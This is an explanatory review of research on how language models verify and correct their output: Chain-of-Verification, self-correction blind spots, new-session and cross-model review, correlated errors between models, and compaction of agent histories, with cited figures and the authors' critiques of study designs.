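A separate question can correct a claim only if the model can answer that question. In Zhang and colleagues' snowballing tests, the models usually could. ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own false claims in a new session, and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The draft had caused those errors. A separate question can't fix an error caused by missing knowledge, because the model has no correct answer to give. In the 2023 biographies, the search-based product PerplexityAI did better than Chain-of-Verification on the rarest facts, despite a lower overall score.

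In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested Chain-of-Verification on questions where errors of knowledge are common. They asked Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B for the molecular formulas of compounds, the space groups of crystals (a classification of their symmetry) and formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). Each model answered each question three times, for a total of 4,427 cases. The error rates count only answers with a value the grading program could read.

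| Claim | Error without checking | Error with Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 18.8% |
| Crystal space group | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Formation energy | 31.3% | 29.5% |

The 29.5% in the formation-energy row comes from a regrade, done because the program had misread a typographic minus sign in about a quarter of the checked answers. Polat and colleagues treat all three results as no real improvement. The drop on formulas was about one error in eight, and they report no significance test for it. They used four calls per answer, so one call must have answered all the questions, as in the two-step variant. Their test shows that hiding the draft recovers very little on questions like these, but without a joint variant for comparison, it can't show whether hiding the draft still matters for current models.

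The errors the models made without checking are consistent with a lack of knowledge. The models got no formulas wrong for the best-known compounds, but 58% wrong for the most recent ones, such as new drugs. When a program checked each formula against a chemical database and gave the model the correct value if the check failed, the error rate fell from 22% to 4%.

Polat and colleagues derive a formula for how much correction can achieve. Let $e_0$ be the error rate before correction, $r_d$ the probability that the check flags a wrong claim, and $r_p$ the probability that a flagged wrong claim becomes right. Let $\phi$ be the probability that the check flags a correct claim, and $\rho$ the probability that rewriting such a claim makes it wrong. The error rate afterwards is

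$$e_1 = e_0(1 - r_d\, r_p) + (1 - e_0)\,\phi\rho.$$

For formulas checked against the database, $e_0 = 0.22$, $r_d = 0.82$ and $r_p = 0.97$. The last term was negligible, so $e_1 \approx 4.5\%$. Without a database, $r_p$ is the probability that the model's own second answer is right. If the model never learned the fact, this probability is close to zero, and even perfect detection leaves the error rate unchanged or slightly higher.

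In a test on formation energies, flagging values on which eight samples disagreed raised detection from 19% to about 94%. But only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after the model tried again, and the overall error rate did not fall.

A model can still use disagreement between its answers to decide when to withhold one. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) train small and mid-sized open models to draft an answer, ask themselves a related question, answer the original question again and abstain if the two answers conflict. In the training examples, the answer to the related question came from a call that did not include the draft. On trivia questions, Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers fell from 22.0% to 9.7% of the total, and its correct answers fell from 77.0% to 74.3%. Abstaining whenever several samples disagreed did almost as well for this model (11.3% wrong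 and 74.0% correct) but made some smaller models withhold many more correct answers.

Agreement between the original claim and the separate answer is less informative than disagreement, because a model can make the same error both times. Majority voting can't remove consistent errors for the same reason. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same multiple-choice option in most pairs of independent samples, including on many questions it got wrong. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about medical images. When a model answered wrongly and then retried the question without seeing its first answer, it made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time, so those errors can't have come from reading the first answer.

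However, Jin and colleagues got better results by changing the question. Their method gets a rival answer from a new call, finds a visual detail that would distinguish the two answers, and asks another new call about that detail without revealing either answer. It accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best method that only hid the original answer. This suggests that some failures lie between the two kinds of error, where the model can't answer the full question reliably but can sometimes answer a narrower one that settles it.

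Hiding misleading text can make a large difference when the model has other evidence. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) paired 499 odd images with false sentences describing what one would normally expect to see. One model call described the image, and a second answered a question using that description and the false sentence. With GPT-5.1, accuracy was 63.7% when the first call also saw the sentence and 84.2% when it didn't. Hiding the sentence from the first call raised accuracy by 3.5 to 8.2 points for four other models and lowered it by 5.2 points for Kimi-K2.5. This is only indirect evidence about a model's own draft because the misleading text came from outside, but the comparison kept the number of calls the same and changed only what the first one saw.

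### Checking claims with search, and what it costs

Search can supply facts that the model lacks. Fan and colleagues found that web search lowered the average hallucination rate of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%. These models searched while answering. The gains were uneven, and GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

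Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, used retrieval only to check answers. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory, and the system split each answer into single claims. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each general medical claim with five passages from the European guidelines, and the system rewrote the claims that the passages seemed to refute. Genuine errors in the final answers fell to 1.7%.

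Masimov and colleagues checked 606 flags by hand and found that only 284 were genuine errors. Another 235 were the verifier's mistakes, and the rest came from conflicts with other sources or older versions of the guidelines. Most research of this kind skips this step and assumes that a flagged claim is wrong. Correction had also introduced 35% of the genuine errors that remained in the final answers. In Polat's formula, $\phi$ and $\rho$ were no longer negligible. The check also varied from run to run. A single run caught about 36 to 41% of the genuine errors that Masimov and colleagues identified, while three runs together caught 71 to 80%.

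Open web search is probably harder than searching a fixed set of documents. *FineVerify* (2026) breaks a search question into its separate conditions and checks candidate answers against them. GPT-5-mini selected the right candidate 99.2% of the time on a fixed collection but 89.0% of the time on a benchmark that needs the live web, although the two tests also used different questions.

The number of calls grows with the number of claims. A biography with 17 facts and one question for each would take 20 calls in the factored variant and 37 with factor-and-revise. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that the separate questions can run in parallel, which limits the extra waiting time but not the cost. By contrast, Polat and colleagues' database method averaged 1.75 model calls per answer and looked up a reference value for only 17% of answers, because it called the model again only after a failed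 check.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that checking claims against supplied evidence with a frontier model costs $8.93 per thousand claims, or about 15 cents for those 17 facts. The frontier model's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to true and false claims, was 73.8%. A specialized model came within one percentage point of that at less than a hundredth of the cost. The first author runs a company that sells claim checking, so independent figures would be useful.

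### How the draft gets back in

Even in the factored variant, the draft can influence the check, because the model plans its questions while reading the draft and may build the suspect claim into them. In an example from Dhuliawala and colleagues, ChatGPT correctly gave the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida's birth date as July 29, 1957, but answered yes when asked whether he was born on July 27. On the category lists, factored checking reached a precision of 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions.

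The effect can be much stronger. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a verifier that showed a vision model a video frame and a claim and asked whether the image supported the claim. It flagged none of 40 claims, though some were deliberately false, and it accepted that a car was blue when the frame contained no car. Yes/no questions don't always fail this badly, and GPT-4 rejected its own false factor of 10733 when asked one. But open questions are safer. In the earlier bridge example, "When did the bridge open?" is better than "Did the bridge open in 1932?" because it doesn't contain the wrong year.

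A planned question can also miss the claim it should test. To illustrate the cross-check, Dhuliawala and colleagues take a draft that mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845 and ask when Texas seceded from Mexico. The answer is 1836, and they say the cross-check should report an inconsistency. Both dates are right because they refer to different events, so a revision that trusted the flag could replace a correct date with a wrong one. *FineVerify* reports one faulty breakdown in a sample of 30 questions, where the model split "nominated twice" for an award into two separate statements that no longer captured the number of nominations.

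The final step of the standard procedure puts the original draft back in the model's context, next to the verification answers, which the prompt describes as coming from "another source". Later systems also bring back the draft for revision. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of self-correction, the prompts instruct the model to answer each verification question independently of earlier responses, then show it the original response when it revises. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives its revising model the original answer with an instruction not to copy it. Cheng and colleagues' results with labelled drafts suggest that such instructions may not be enough.

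One way to close this leak is to give the final call only the claims that passed the cross-check. Factor-and-revise makes this possible because it identifies the consistent facts before the revision, which may explain part of its lead on the biographies. The drawback is that the revision loses anything in the draft that no question covered, such as an explanation or a link between two facts, unless someone puts it back.

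## Reviewing finished work in a new session or with another model

Checking claims one at a time misses some mistakes. Two functions in a program can each be correct and still treat the same date differently, and a budget can leave out a cost. Finding these mistakes requires reviewing the whole piece. Most people ask for this review in the same chat, with a message like "check what you just wrote". The model then reviews the work with the entire conversation in context, including whatever led it to the mistakes. A user can instead paste the finished work into a new session or give it to a different model.

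### Why a second look in the same chat disappoints

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested same-session review on questions with known answers. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the first answer and the review in context. The researchers didn't tell it whether its first answer was right.

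| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, school maths | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, school maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

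All the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per set, so a drop of 2.5 points is five questions. Still, no score in the table ends above its starting point. Other wordings of the review request lowered scores less in some cases, but none raised them. GPT-3.5's sharp drop on common-sense questions probably comes from the request itself. Those questions are multiple choice, and the wrong options often look relevant, so a prompt to look for problems pushes the model to pick a different option.

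Huang, Chen and colleagues found that earlier papers reporting large gains from the same procedure had used the answer key to stop the review as soon as an answer was right. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on school maths rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, because the review could never change a correct answer. Without it, GPT-3.5 kept its first maths answer about three-quarters of the time, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. Having three copies of the model criticize each other's answers scored 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer, but a plain majority vote over the same number of answers reached 88.2%.

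These experiments predate reasoning models. They also had no condition in which a new session reviewed the same answers, so they can't show whether the old conversation was the problem or whether the models couldn't recognize a wrong answer.

### The self-correction blind spot

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate the two explanations by putting the same error either at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model answered. In Tsui's example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the error is "The answer is 3." When the model's own reply began with the error, the model stopped there without correcting it, but when the error came from the user, the model replied that the answer is 2.

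Let $P_{\text{own}}$ be the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer after an error in its own reply, and $P_{\text{user}}$ the share after the same error in the user's message. The self-correction blind spot is

$$B = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}}.$$

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The errors ranged from trivial ones like the sum above to real mistakes from model-written solutions. On school maths problems with a planted mistake, the models reached the right answer 88% of the time when the mistake came from the user and 18% of the time when it was in their own reply, so they had the knowledge to fix most of these mistakes. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

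Tsui traces the effect to training data. Developers teach models to follow instructions using polished answers, which almost never show a writer noticing and correcting a mistake. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included such corrections cut its blind spot by 76%.

Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot in these tests, and some did slightly better on errors in their own reply. The Qwen3 models make a good comparison because users can switch their reasoning on and off. After an error in its own reply, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 12% of the time with reasoning off and 84% with it on. One exception was an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which kept a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions. Among closed models, the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

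The 64.5% applies to planted errors, most of which the models could correct when they came from a user, so it does not estimate how many mistakes a new session would fix. Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same models met these mistakes in a user's message, they reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8% of cases, and a plain retry might have fixed some of those.

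A request for a review also falls between the two conditions. The error is in the model's earlier message, but the model answers in a new turn, as it does when replying to a user's mistake. Tsui notes that the design cannot separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where the model starts writing. Asking for a check may therefore remove some of the blind spot, even in the old chat.

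*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested a task closer to everyday use, in which models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and then rated whether their patches were correct. GPT-5 rated its own incorrect patches higher than Claude Sonnet 4 did. A generally stricter rater would have marked down the correct patches too, so strictness alone doesn't explain the gap, though Claude may have been better at spotting the faults. The bias persisted in reasoning models, so Tsui's good results for them may not carry over to judging finished work.

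### Cross-Context Review

In a direct test, Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review the same work in the old session and in a new one. The model wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each then received five planted errors, 150 in all. One error made a function for counting business days treat Saturdays as working days, and another, in a script, credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic created. The model reviewed every piece three times in each of four ways, for a total of 360 reviews.

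A program compared the findings with the planted errors by line number, shared keywords and type of error. The scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{planted errors found}}{\text{all findings}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{planted errors found}}{\text{all planted errors}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A reviewer that reports everything as an error has high recall but poor precision, while one that reports only the finding it is most sure of tends to have high precision but poor recall. The table shows scores averaged across reviews, so the F1 column can't be calculated exactly from the two columns before it.

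| Review | What the reviewer sees | Errors found, of 5 | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The finished work | 1.4 | 3.1 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 1.4 | 4.2 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The original request and the finished work | 1.1 | 3.2 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
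| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 1.1 | 4.4 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

On average, a review in a new session found 1.4 of the five planted errors and raised 3.1 false alarms. One review in the old session found as many errors and raised about one more false alarm. Either way, more than 70% of the planted errors were missed. Both counts are rough, because the scoring program treated a genuine defect as a false alarm if nobody had planted it, and it could give credit for a finding that named the right line but described a different problem.

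The new session did statistically significantly better than only one alternative, a second review in the old session. If it were no better than that, a gap this large would turn up by chance about 4 times in 1,000 ($p = 0.004$). Compared with the new session with the request, $p$ was 0.057, and compared with a single review in the old session, it was 0.26. The data therefore support opening a new session for a second review, but they don't establish that a new session beats asking once in the old one.

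The first version of the paper went further, stating that the ranking held in all three runs, but it tested only the first, in which the new session scored 37.2 and the single same-session review 25.7. The ranking did not hold in the other two. In the second run, the new session scored 25.0 and the single same-session review 28.6. In the third, the new session scored 23.7, slightly below even the repeated same-session review at 23.9.

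While reusing the data, Song excluded the third run of single same-session reviews. In that run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they may not be the model's own output. The run had a low score, 19.4, and including it would make all three comparisons significant. The remaining records also lack the model's raw output, and Song calls them unverified.

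Language also complicates the comparison. Reviews in the old session were in Korean, like the conversation, while many in the new session were in English. The matching program compared keywords with Korean descriptions, so it may have missed some errors that the English reviews found, but the model may also reason better in English. The revised paper argues that language can't explain the whole difference, because the new sessions that saw the request also worked in English and did worse. Song's follow-up, which reuses these reviews, weakens that argument by reporting that in the first run, 20 of the 30 new-session reviews were in English and those in the other conditions were mostly in Korean.

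The paper is a single-author preprint without peer review, and it covers one model and one kind of material. However, the method takes little compute to try. The model reads about 5,000 tokens in a new review session, whereas a session used to produce a long document often contains more than 50,000.

Song also used the method on the paper itself. One new session found 15 errors in the draft, and a later one that focused on references found wrong or invented author names in 7 of 15 entries. The first version still credited Tsui with figures that do not appear in Tsui's paper. A reviewer that receives only a manuscript can't compare its citations with their sources.

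### How good a checker has to be

People often use a reviewer as a gate, keeping the answers it accepts and setting aside the rest. The value of this depends on three rates. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects (its catch rate), and $f$ the share of correct answers that it rejects (its false-rejection rate). Out of all answers, $(1-e)(1-f)$ are correct and accepted, while $e(1-d)$ are wrong and accepted. The coverage $C$, or the share of answers that get through, and the accuracy $A$ among them are therefore

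$$C = (1-e)(1-f) + e(1-d), \qquad A = \frac{(1-e)(1-f)}{C}.$$

Suppose the writer is wrong 20% of the time, and the checker catches 60% of the errors but also rejects 10% of the correct answers. Out of 100 answers, 72 correct ones and 8 wrong ones get through. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90% among the accepted answers, but 20 answers are rejected. If the checker shares the writer's blind spot and catches only 20% of the errors, 16 wrong answers get through with the 72 correct ones, and accuracy is about 82%, hardly better than with no checker.

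Accuracy improves only if $d > f$, meaning that the checker rejects a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones. When the two rates are equal, it throws away some of the work without improving accuracy. In the first case, 8 of the 20 rejected answers are correct. In the second, 8 of the 12 are. If the writer improves until only 5% of its answers are wrong, about three quarters of the first checker's rejections are mistaken. This is one reason review did so little for GPT-4 on school maths. GPT-4 was right 95.5% of the time, so nearly every answer it could change was already correct.

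A program can also ask the writer to try again until the checker accepts an answer, instead of setting rejected answers aside. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measure how much this can help with $A - (1-e)$, which they call verifier gain. In their tests with up to ten attempts per problem, verifier gain predicted well which writer-checker pairs would improve most.

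Like majority voting, retrying only helps with errors that vary between attempts. If each attempt at every question has a 20% chance of being wrong, the first checker raises final accuracy to about 90%. If the writer always gets the same 20% of questions wrong, final accuracy stays at 80%, and a rejection is useful only as a warning to the user.

### A different model as the reviewer

The obvious way to raise $d$ is to pick a reviewer that makes different mistakes from the model that did the work. Lu and colleagues compared how well 21 open models from four families checked one another's answers on tasks from Sudoku to science questions. Each checker received only the problem and the proposed answer, so even a model checking its own work had a fresh context.

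Self-checking still brought the smallest gains, checking by another model from the same family brought slightly more, and checking by a model from a different family brought the most. Models that were better at solving the problems wrongly accepted more of their own answers and more from their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. So a new session doesn't remove all of a model's bias towards its own solutions. A model that made an error when solving a problem is likely to repeat the faulty reasoning when it checks the answer. The experiment didn't include same-session reviews, so it can't show how much the fresh context contributed.

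Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models gain little from self-checking partly because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Checking was generally most useful in mathematics and logic. Some of these problems, such as Sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve.

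The follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), added other companies' models to the earlier experiment. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the same 30 pieces in 540 sessions, bringing the total to 900. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of about 32, compared with 28.6 for Claude in a new session, but the difference is not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 24 and 27, so a weaker model from another company offered no advantage over reviewing with Claude again.

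The more interesting result is about which errors the reviewers found. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, which is 41.2% of the 85 errors that at least one of them found. Two reviews by different models therefore covered more than two by Claude:

| Two reviews in new sessions | Planted errors found by at least one | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
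| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 | 42.7% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 | 52.4% |

The last row leaves out one piece because a review of it failed. The 14-point gain from replacing the second Claude review with a GPT-5.4 review is significant ($p = 0.006$). But GPT-5.4 also found more errors than Claude by itself, so the benefit may come from using a different model, a stronger reviewer, or both. Two GPT-5.4 reviews came within about four points of the mixed pair, and that gap could easily be chance. Adding reviewers of equal strength would help separate these two explanations, as would having GPT-5.4 write the pieces and Claude review them.

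The 56.7% is also at the top of the range for the mixed pairs, which covered between 44.7% and 56.7% across the runs. Claude found 56 errors in its first run but only 37 and 29 in the others. GPT-5.4 worked inside a coding tool that can read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the answer files, but it may still have had access to them. When Song made a similar comparison using published results from another benchmark, the mixed pair was ahead by only 0.5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

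The overlap between single reviews allows a rough comparison of the two remedies. On average, two Claude reviews in separate new sessions shared 52.2% of the errors found by either, and a new-session and a same-session review by Claude shared 59.9%. The overlap was 46.1% between Claude and GPT-5.4 and 36.5% between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Changing the session seems to have had little effect on which errors were found, but changing the model did make a difference. Song treats these figures as descriptive, because overlap also falls when one reviewer finds fewer errors than another.

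### When models share the same errors

Reviewers from different companies are not independent. If Claude's and GPT-5.4's findings had been unrelated, their combined coverage in the first run would have been about

$$0.373 + 0.427 - 0.373 \times 0.427 = 64\%$$

instead of 56.7%. Some errors were easy for both models to find, and others were hard for both. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised coverage only to 58.0%.

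Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the same problem on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a second set of questions with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. A strong reviewer may therefore make the same mistakes as a strong writer, even if it knows more than a weak reviewer.

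Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the other models. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the key contained the same mistake. Shared errors lower $d$ in the formula.

Using random choice as the baseline for these comparisons can overstate how much two models have in common, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some answer keys are themselves wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's preference for particular answer positions. On 46 difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models still gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, and all four were wrong on six questions. However, the sample is small, and not all of the agreement was statistically significant.

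Whatever causes models to agree, a tempting wrong answer that misled the writer may also mislead the reviewer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Agreement between models is a poor substitute for checking the work with a test, a database or a person when one is available.

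### What a reviewer loses without the requirements

A reviewer that sees only the finished work can find contradictions and false statements, but it can't tell whether the work does what the user wanted. If the business-day function was for a shop that opens on Saturdays, counting Saturdays would be correct, but a reviewer without the request would report it as a bug. The opposite mistake, missing a real bug, is harder to notice. If the user asked for public holidays to be excluded and the function ignores them, the code may look complete to anyone who hasn't read the request.

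Song's results seem to favor hiding the request anyway. Claude scored 28.6 without the request and 23.8 with it, but the difference is not significant. In the follow-up, hiding the request raised F1 by 2.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and barely changed it for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test the follow-up differences for significance, and Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 points if failed calls count as reviews that found nothing.

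The effect of including the request also varied by kind of work, which the averages don't show. On code, GPT-5.4 scored 37.2 with the request and 29.8 without it. On presentation scripts, it scored 15.4 with the request and 25.8 without it. Each score covers only ten pieces, but the pattern is plausible because a request for a program usually defines correct behavior, while a request for a talk leaves much more open.

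The experiment was also a poor test of how much the user's request helps a reviewer. The planted errors were things like false facts, contradictions and misleading passages, and a reviewer can spot many of these without knowing what the user asked for. The request would probably matter more in a test that planted violations of the user's instructions.

A review can also look more effective than it is when its prompt includes requirements that the original prompt left out. Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated a published test in which a model had to write text under set constraints. Review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the review prompt explained the constraints more fully than the original prompt had. When they put the full explanation into the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and review lowered it to 75.1.

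A sensible compromise is to give the reviewer the requirements without the conversation. The user can list what the work must do, as in a consolidated prompt, and leave out the writer's explanations of its choices. If the user worries that the list will narrow the review, they can make two calls, one with only the finished work and one that checks it against the list. Song's experiments did not test this combination.

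A reviewing model from another company may also need background facts. Song estimates that about 9% of the other models' false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge, and in most of these the model claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist. Including the relevant documentation should prevent some of these false alarms.

Someone still has to decide which findings to act on. The reviewers raised roughly two false alarms for every planted error they found, so acting on every finding could do more harm than good. Their severity ratings are only a weak guide. The other companies' models rated 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of their false alarms. Pasting the whole list into the original chat leaves the decision to a model that still has its old reasoning in context. It is safer to check each finding first, by running the code or looking up the source,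 and to send back only the confirmed ones.

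## Compacting an agent's history, or clearing it and resuming from saved work

When someone restarts a chat or pastes work into a new session, they choose what goes into the context for the next model call. When an agent runs a long job, software usually makes that choice. An agent is a program that calls a language model and carries out any actions specified in the output, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. It adds each result to the context and calls the model again, until an output specifies no further action.

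*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks Codex to fix a TypeError, a common Python error, in main.py. Codex reads the file, finds the problem on line 42, edits the line and runs the tests. The test output is so long that the agent has to cut its history.

Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can read in one call. Context rot can lower accuracy well before the history reaches that limit. Cost also grows, because the agent sends the whole history with every call. If each step adds $k$ tokens, then over $n$ steps the model reads

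$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. At 1,000 tokens per step, 100 steps produce a history of only 100,000 tokens, but the model has read about 5 million along the way. Providers charge less for text they have cached from the previous call, which reduces the bill without changing how it grows.

### Compaction, step by step

Most coding agents cut the history in much the same way:

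1. The agent program notices that the history has passed a threshold. Codex has a token threshold for each model, set below the context window. Google's Gemini CLI uses a percentage of the window, which the user can change.
2. The program sends the history to a model with an instruction to summarize it. This is often the model that has been doing the work.
3. The summary replaces the history. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, stays as it was. Some systems also keep the user's original request word for word.
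4. The agent calls the model with this shorter context and continues. New steps accumulate after the summary until the history passes the threshold again, and the next summary is then partly a summary of the last one.

Some agents also trim their history in ways that take less compute than summarizing it. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Code shortens large tool outputs before resorting to a summary, and the open-source agent OpenCode can drop the outputs of old tool calls.

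The instruction in step 2 may be a single sentence or a detailed outline. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (VG and PS, 2026), a company's paper about its own product, describes a prompt for a summary of the goal, the facts and identifiers found so far, the finished and pending work, and the next step. A program then removes any file paths, error lines or numbers in the summary that do not occur in the source text. This can catch an invented file name, but not a wrong one already in the history.

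Agents usually keep the full transcript in storage, so they could write a new summary from it before every call. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with Claude Fable 5, reading an 800,000-token history would cost $8, and writing a 100,000-token summary would cost $5 and take about 26 minutes. Agents therefore carry the old summary forward, so anything it left out is also missing from later summaries. After each compaction, Codex warns that accuracy may fall in long conversations and with repeated summaries.

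### Resetting and resuming from files

After a full reset, the new session starts with the operator's instructions, the task and whatever the old session saved. In the main.py example, the edit to line 42 is still in the file, and the agent can run the tests again to see what failed. It can't recover the user's request from the code, so someone has to restate it or include it in a handoff note. Compaction could preserve or lose any of the following: the request, the decision about the fix and the test results.

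A handoff note and a compaction summary can look almost identical, but a user can read and correct the note before the new session starts. Automatic compaction runs in the middle of a job, often with nobody watching.

The two methods also leave different errors behind. A reset removes mistaken reasoning from the context but leaves wrong edits in the files, and the model may treat them as finished work when it resumes. Compaction also leaves those edits in place, and it removes the mistaken reasoning only if the summary omits it.

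### How often agents finish the job after compaction

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of compaction on 200 tasks: 79 web searches for hard-to-find facts, 96 software bugs from SWE-bench and 25 office tasks from an internal collection. A single agent, the executor, did all the work, running on Claude Opus 4.8 for search and coding and on GPT-5.5 Codex for the office tasks. The researchers kept only tasks that the executor had solved in three runs out of three.

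They took one successful run of each task and cut it at 25%, 50% or 75% of its length. A second model, the compactor, summarized the history before the cut in about 10% as many characters, using up to 30 calls to revise the summary to that length. The executor then continued from the files as they stood at the cut, with the original task and the summary in context. It could take at most $T - b$ actions, where $T$ is the number of actions in the original run and $b$ is the number before the cut.

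Across twelve compactors, the executor finished 56.7% of the tasks on average. It finished the most with summaries by Claude Opus 5 (68.5%), followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash (65.5%), and the fewest with summaries by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro (46.0%). The tasks, executor and action limits were the same for every compactor, and the 95% confidence intervals for the best and worst do not overlap, so the quality of the summary matters.

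It is less clear how much of the fall from 100% comes from compaction. The 100% was measured in the three selection runs, and Chen and colleagues do not compare against a continuation that kept its full history under the same action limit. Such a continuation would probably have scored below 100% too.

One reason is the way they chose the tasks. A task that the executor solves 80% of the time will pass three runs in a row about half the time, and may then fail the fourth. Suppose that the success rates $p$ of the candidate tasks were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among those solved three times out of three, the average success rate would be

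$$\frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p^3\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^3\,dp} = \frac{1/5}{1/4} = 80\%.$$

Real tasks probably cluster nearer to "always" and "never", which would make this effect smaller, but it wouldn't vanish.

The action limit may matter more, because it gives the new run exactly as many actions as one successful run needed. An executor with its full history would be about as likely to need more actions the next time as fewer, so the limit alone could stop up to about half of such runs. In the experiment, more than 91% of the failed runs in each type of task had used all their actions. Even the successful runs used a median of 86% of their allowance on coding tasks and 93% on office tasks.

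Chen and colleagues argue that the action limit alone does not explain the 43-point fall. Search tasks with more actions left did not succeed significantly more often than other search tasks cut at the same point, and coding tasks cut at 75% succeeded less often when they had a larger allowance. But this only compares larger allowances with smaller ones, and every allowance was only what the first run had needed. The fall is therefore best read as an upper bound on the damage done by the summaries.

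The scores are also noisier than they seem. Chen and colleagues describe them as averages over three continuations, but for eleven of the twelve compactors, every score corresponds to a whole number of tasks, such as 137 of 200 for Opus 5. Averages over three runs would usually include thirds of a task, so the scores look more like results from one run per task.

The 10% target allows shorter summaries than models tend to write for short histories, and longer ones than they tend to write for long histories. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026), four open models summarized histories of different lengths without a fixed target. A history of about 2,000 tokens produced a summary of about 1,000, but one of 98,000 tokens produced only about 3,000. Asking for a very detailed summary made little difference. In CompAct-Bench, the average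 coding history at the earliest cut was 2,300 tokens, so the target allowed a summary of about 230. An agent in normal use would have no reason to compact such a short history.

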